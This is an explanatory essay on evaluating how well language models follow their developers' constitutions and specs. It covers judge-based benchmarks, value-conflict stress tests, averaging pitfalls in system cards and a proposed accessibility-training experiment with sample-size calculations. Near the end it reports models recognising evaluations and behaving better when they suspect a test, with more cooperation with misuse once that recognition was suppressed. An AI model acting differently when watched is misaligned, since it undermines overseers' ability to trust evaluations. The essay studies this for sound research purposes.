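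Sixteen models answered the 2,360 prompts, and other models judged whether each answer followed the statement. The main comparison used each developer's own model as the judge, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's principles when judged by that developer's model. Anthropic's model followed its statements 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

These scores don't show what a model learned from its constitution. Overall, Claude models followed OpenAI's spec better than OpenAI's own models did, though Anthropic presumably never trained them on it. Much of a spec describes good behavior that any developer would want. The exception was a statement that refusals should usually be a single sentence with a brief apology. Most models, including Claude, did poorly on it, while the GPT models did well. A preference that specific probably has to come from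 training, so following it is better evidence that a model learned from its spec.

The judges could also be too literal. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording as well as the judges.

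Twenty prompts are enough to reveal a complete failure but too few to measure a partial one. If a model passes 14 of 20, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

### Values in conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) covered far more values in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from the 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write, for each pair, a request that made it hard to satisfy both. They then added versions in which the user clearly favored one side. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

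Random pairing covers rare values much better. In 150,000 pairs, each value appears about 91 times on average, however rarely Claude expresses it. Random pairing also puts values under the kind of pressure that a rare principle often faces.

The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 models and rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among the models. The researchers also had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the five models disagreed least and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps locate principles that are unclear or that contradict each other.

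The method is much less useful for finding a principle that every model neglects. If all 12 models leave out the description of a chart, the method won't flag the request, because the models agree. The list of values also came from what Claude expressed, so it leaves out any value Claude never expressed. The judges agreed only moderately about compliance, with each pair giving the same verdict about 70% of the time.

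### What a zero can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section that scores the company's models against its constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of that section, describes a test that covers 40 areas of the constitution and rates models from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions, including honesty and psychological security. Mythos Preview beat earlier models on eight dimensions and was statistically tied with the next-best model on the other seven.

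Some dimensions apply only occasionally. One of them, "novel entity", concerns how the model treats its own existence when the topic arises. In a conversation about taxes it never arises, and the natural score on a scale centered on zero is zero. If the average includes those zeros, then

average score = share of conversations that engage the dimension × average score in those conversations

If a principle matters in one conversation in a thousand and the rest score zero, a model that gets the lowest score, −3, whenever the principle matters averages −0.003, and one that gets the highest, +3, averages +0.003. Both round to zero, which is also the score of a model that was never tested on the principle. The same problem may affect the constitution's hard limits, where Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a low score relative to the other dimensions. The model may be weak there, or few conversations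 may have come near a hard limit.

In later system cards, Anthropic found that adherence improved in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a particularly high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no separate section on adherence. Its broadest test of behavior is an automated audit, in which one model probes another in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. The newest card, for Mythos 5.2 in November, also includes such an audit, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

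In the September audit, a judge scored every session on several dozen dimensions, so it checked even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda, though it could decline to score in some cases. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. But comparing models doesn't help much with a rare dimension. If only four of the 4,100 sessions engage it and the rest count as zero, two models that differ by a full point in those four will differ by only 0.001 on average.

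The September card also has dedicated tests for child safety and stereotyping, but none for accessibility or respect for minority cultures. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well. This limit applies to behavior that appears once in a million conversations for no visible reason. A rare principle is easier to test because only the situation is rare, and a tester can create it at will.

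*Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates specifications models write for computer programs, stores each result with its denominator and the status of the evidence, so missing evidence doesn't count as a score of zero. A system card could likewise state how many conversations engaged each principle and give the average score for those conversations alone.

### A proposed experiment

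Even a precise score for one principle can't show where the behavior came from, because outsiders don't know how many training prompts involved that principle. The following design would control that number, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Researchers would first remove every prompt that touches on disability from a prompt set. They would then train otherwise identical models with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 prompts labeled under the accessibility principle, replacing unrelated prompts to keep the total the same. They would train each of these four versions twice, once with documents explaining the principle and once with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, because extra text can itself change a model. A ninth model would have a constitution that lacks the principle, no disability prompts and no explanation.

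| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| The model before this training, and the model without the principle | Training on the other principles improves accessibility |
| The model without the principle, and the model with the principle but no prompts | Labels made under the principle on unrelated prompts have an effect |
| 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts, all without an explanation | Examples of the principle improve accessibility |
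| No prompts, with and without an explanation | An explanation works without examples |
| 10 prompts with an explanation, and 100 without | If the two do equally well, an explanation makes 10 examples as useful as 100 |

Persona selection predicts a large improvement in the first row, before the researchers add any disability prompts. They could also train a tenth model on the 1,000 disability prompts, with labels made under other principles, to test whether those principles can supply the missing training signal.

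The test situations should differ from the training prompts in more than wording. If the training prompts are chats with blind users about documents, the test could include deaf and dyslexic users, coding tasks, and people who never state their disability. The test should also include situations where the principle is harder to follow. For example, a user might mention a screen reader early in a long conversation and later ask for a two-sentence summary of a chart, or a manager might give a coding agent an hour to build a video page for a school with deaf pupils. If the principle were easy to follow, nearly every model might comply, with or without the training. The test also needs requests where disability is irrelevant, to catch a model that brings it up with everyone.

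### How many prompts and how many training runs

Suppose one model follows the principle in 60% of test situations and another in 70%. The number of prompts needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 prompts per model. Telling 60% from 65% would take nearly 1,500.

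With 20 prompts per model, as in SpecEval, a difference between true rates of 60% and 70% would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. Finding 350 relevant prompts in random user conversations would take about 350,000 conversations if one in a thousand is relevant.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Five versions of the same request about a chart provide less information than five different requests. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs three times as many prompts, or about 1,050.

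More prompts can't make up for having only one training run per condition. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because of the random seed, which sets, for example, the order of the training examples. If the seed alone makes compliance vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about seven points, however many prompts the test contains, so a 10-point gap could easily be luck. With 350 prompts and five runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, which is roughly what is needed to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. A sixth run per condition would allow for the difficulty of estimating the variation between runs from so few runs.

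Nine conditions with six runs each make 54 training runs, which is practical for a small open model but very expensive for a frontier one. Each run with 10 disability prompts should use a different set of 10, since the result may depend heavily on which prompts are in the set. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the most important ones in advance.

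### Ruling out other explanations

A model may score high only because it already made its answers accessible before this training. To check for this, researchers can test both the starting model and the model whose constitution lacks the principle. If the starting model already describes charts 90% of the time, they need harder situations or another principle.

The judge may reward an answer for mentioning accessibility even if the answer is no use to a disabled person. Researchers can check for this with answers written for the test, such as one that speaks warmly about screen readers but doesn't describe the chart, and one that describes the chart fully but never mentions disability. The judge should prefer the second. It would be better still to measure the result directly, by giving someone the text of the answer without the chart and asking which year had the highest sales. For web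 pages, disabled people could try the finished page.

Random errors by the judge also make a difference harder to detect. If the judge wrongly fails 15% of good answers and passes 15% of bad ones, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many prompts.

A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Its constitutional adherence had also improved. That improvement could be real, but the model's suspicion makes it harder to interpret. In Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to recognizing an evaluation. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misbehavior, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations.

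Researchers could repeat that check on the accessibility test. They could also adapt prompts from real conversations, mentioning the disability only in passing, and compare compliance between answers whose reasoning mentions possibly being tested and answers whose reasoning doesn't. That comparison misses any unstated suspicion.

Undetected overlap between training and test prompts could make memorization look like transfer. Del Pinal and colleagues had two models screen their training prompts for the left-out categories. A stricter check would search the data from every training stage, including helpfulness conversations and the documents. An explanation that works through a case, such as that of a blind user and a chart, also contains an example, so researchers should run one version of the explanation without worked cases.

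Overlap can also come from the model that writes the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that different models favored different topics and styles, so they used three. For this experiment, one model could write the training prompts and another the test prompts, with people adding some of their own. The researchers should measure each test prompt's distance from the nearest training prompt and report compliance at each distance. If the model describes charts only when the request closely resembles one from training, it has learned to handle that kind of request but hasn't learned the principle.
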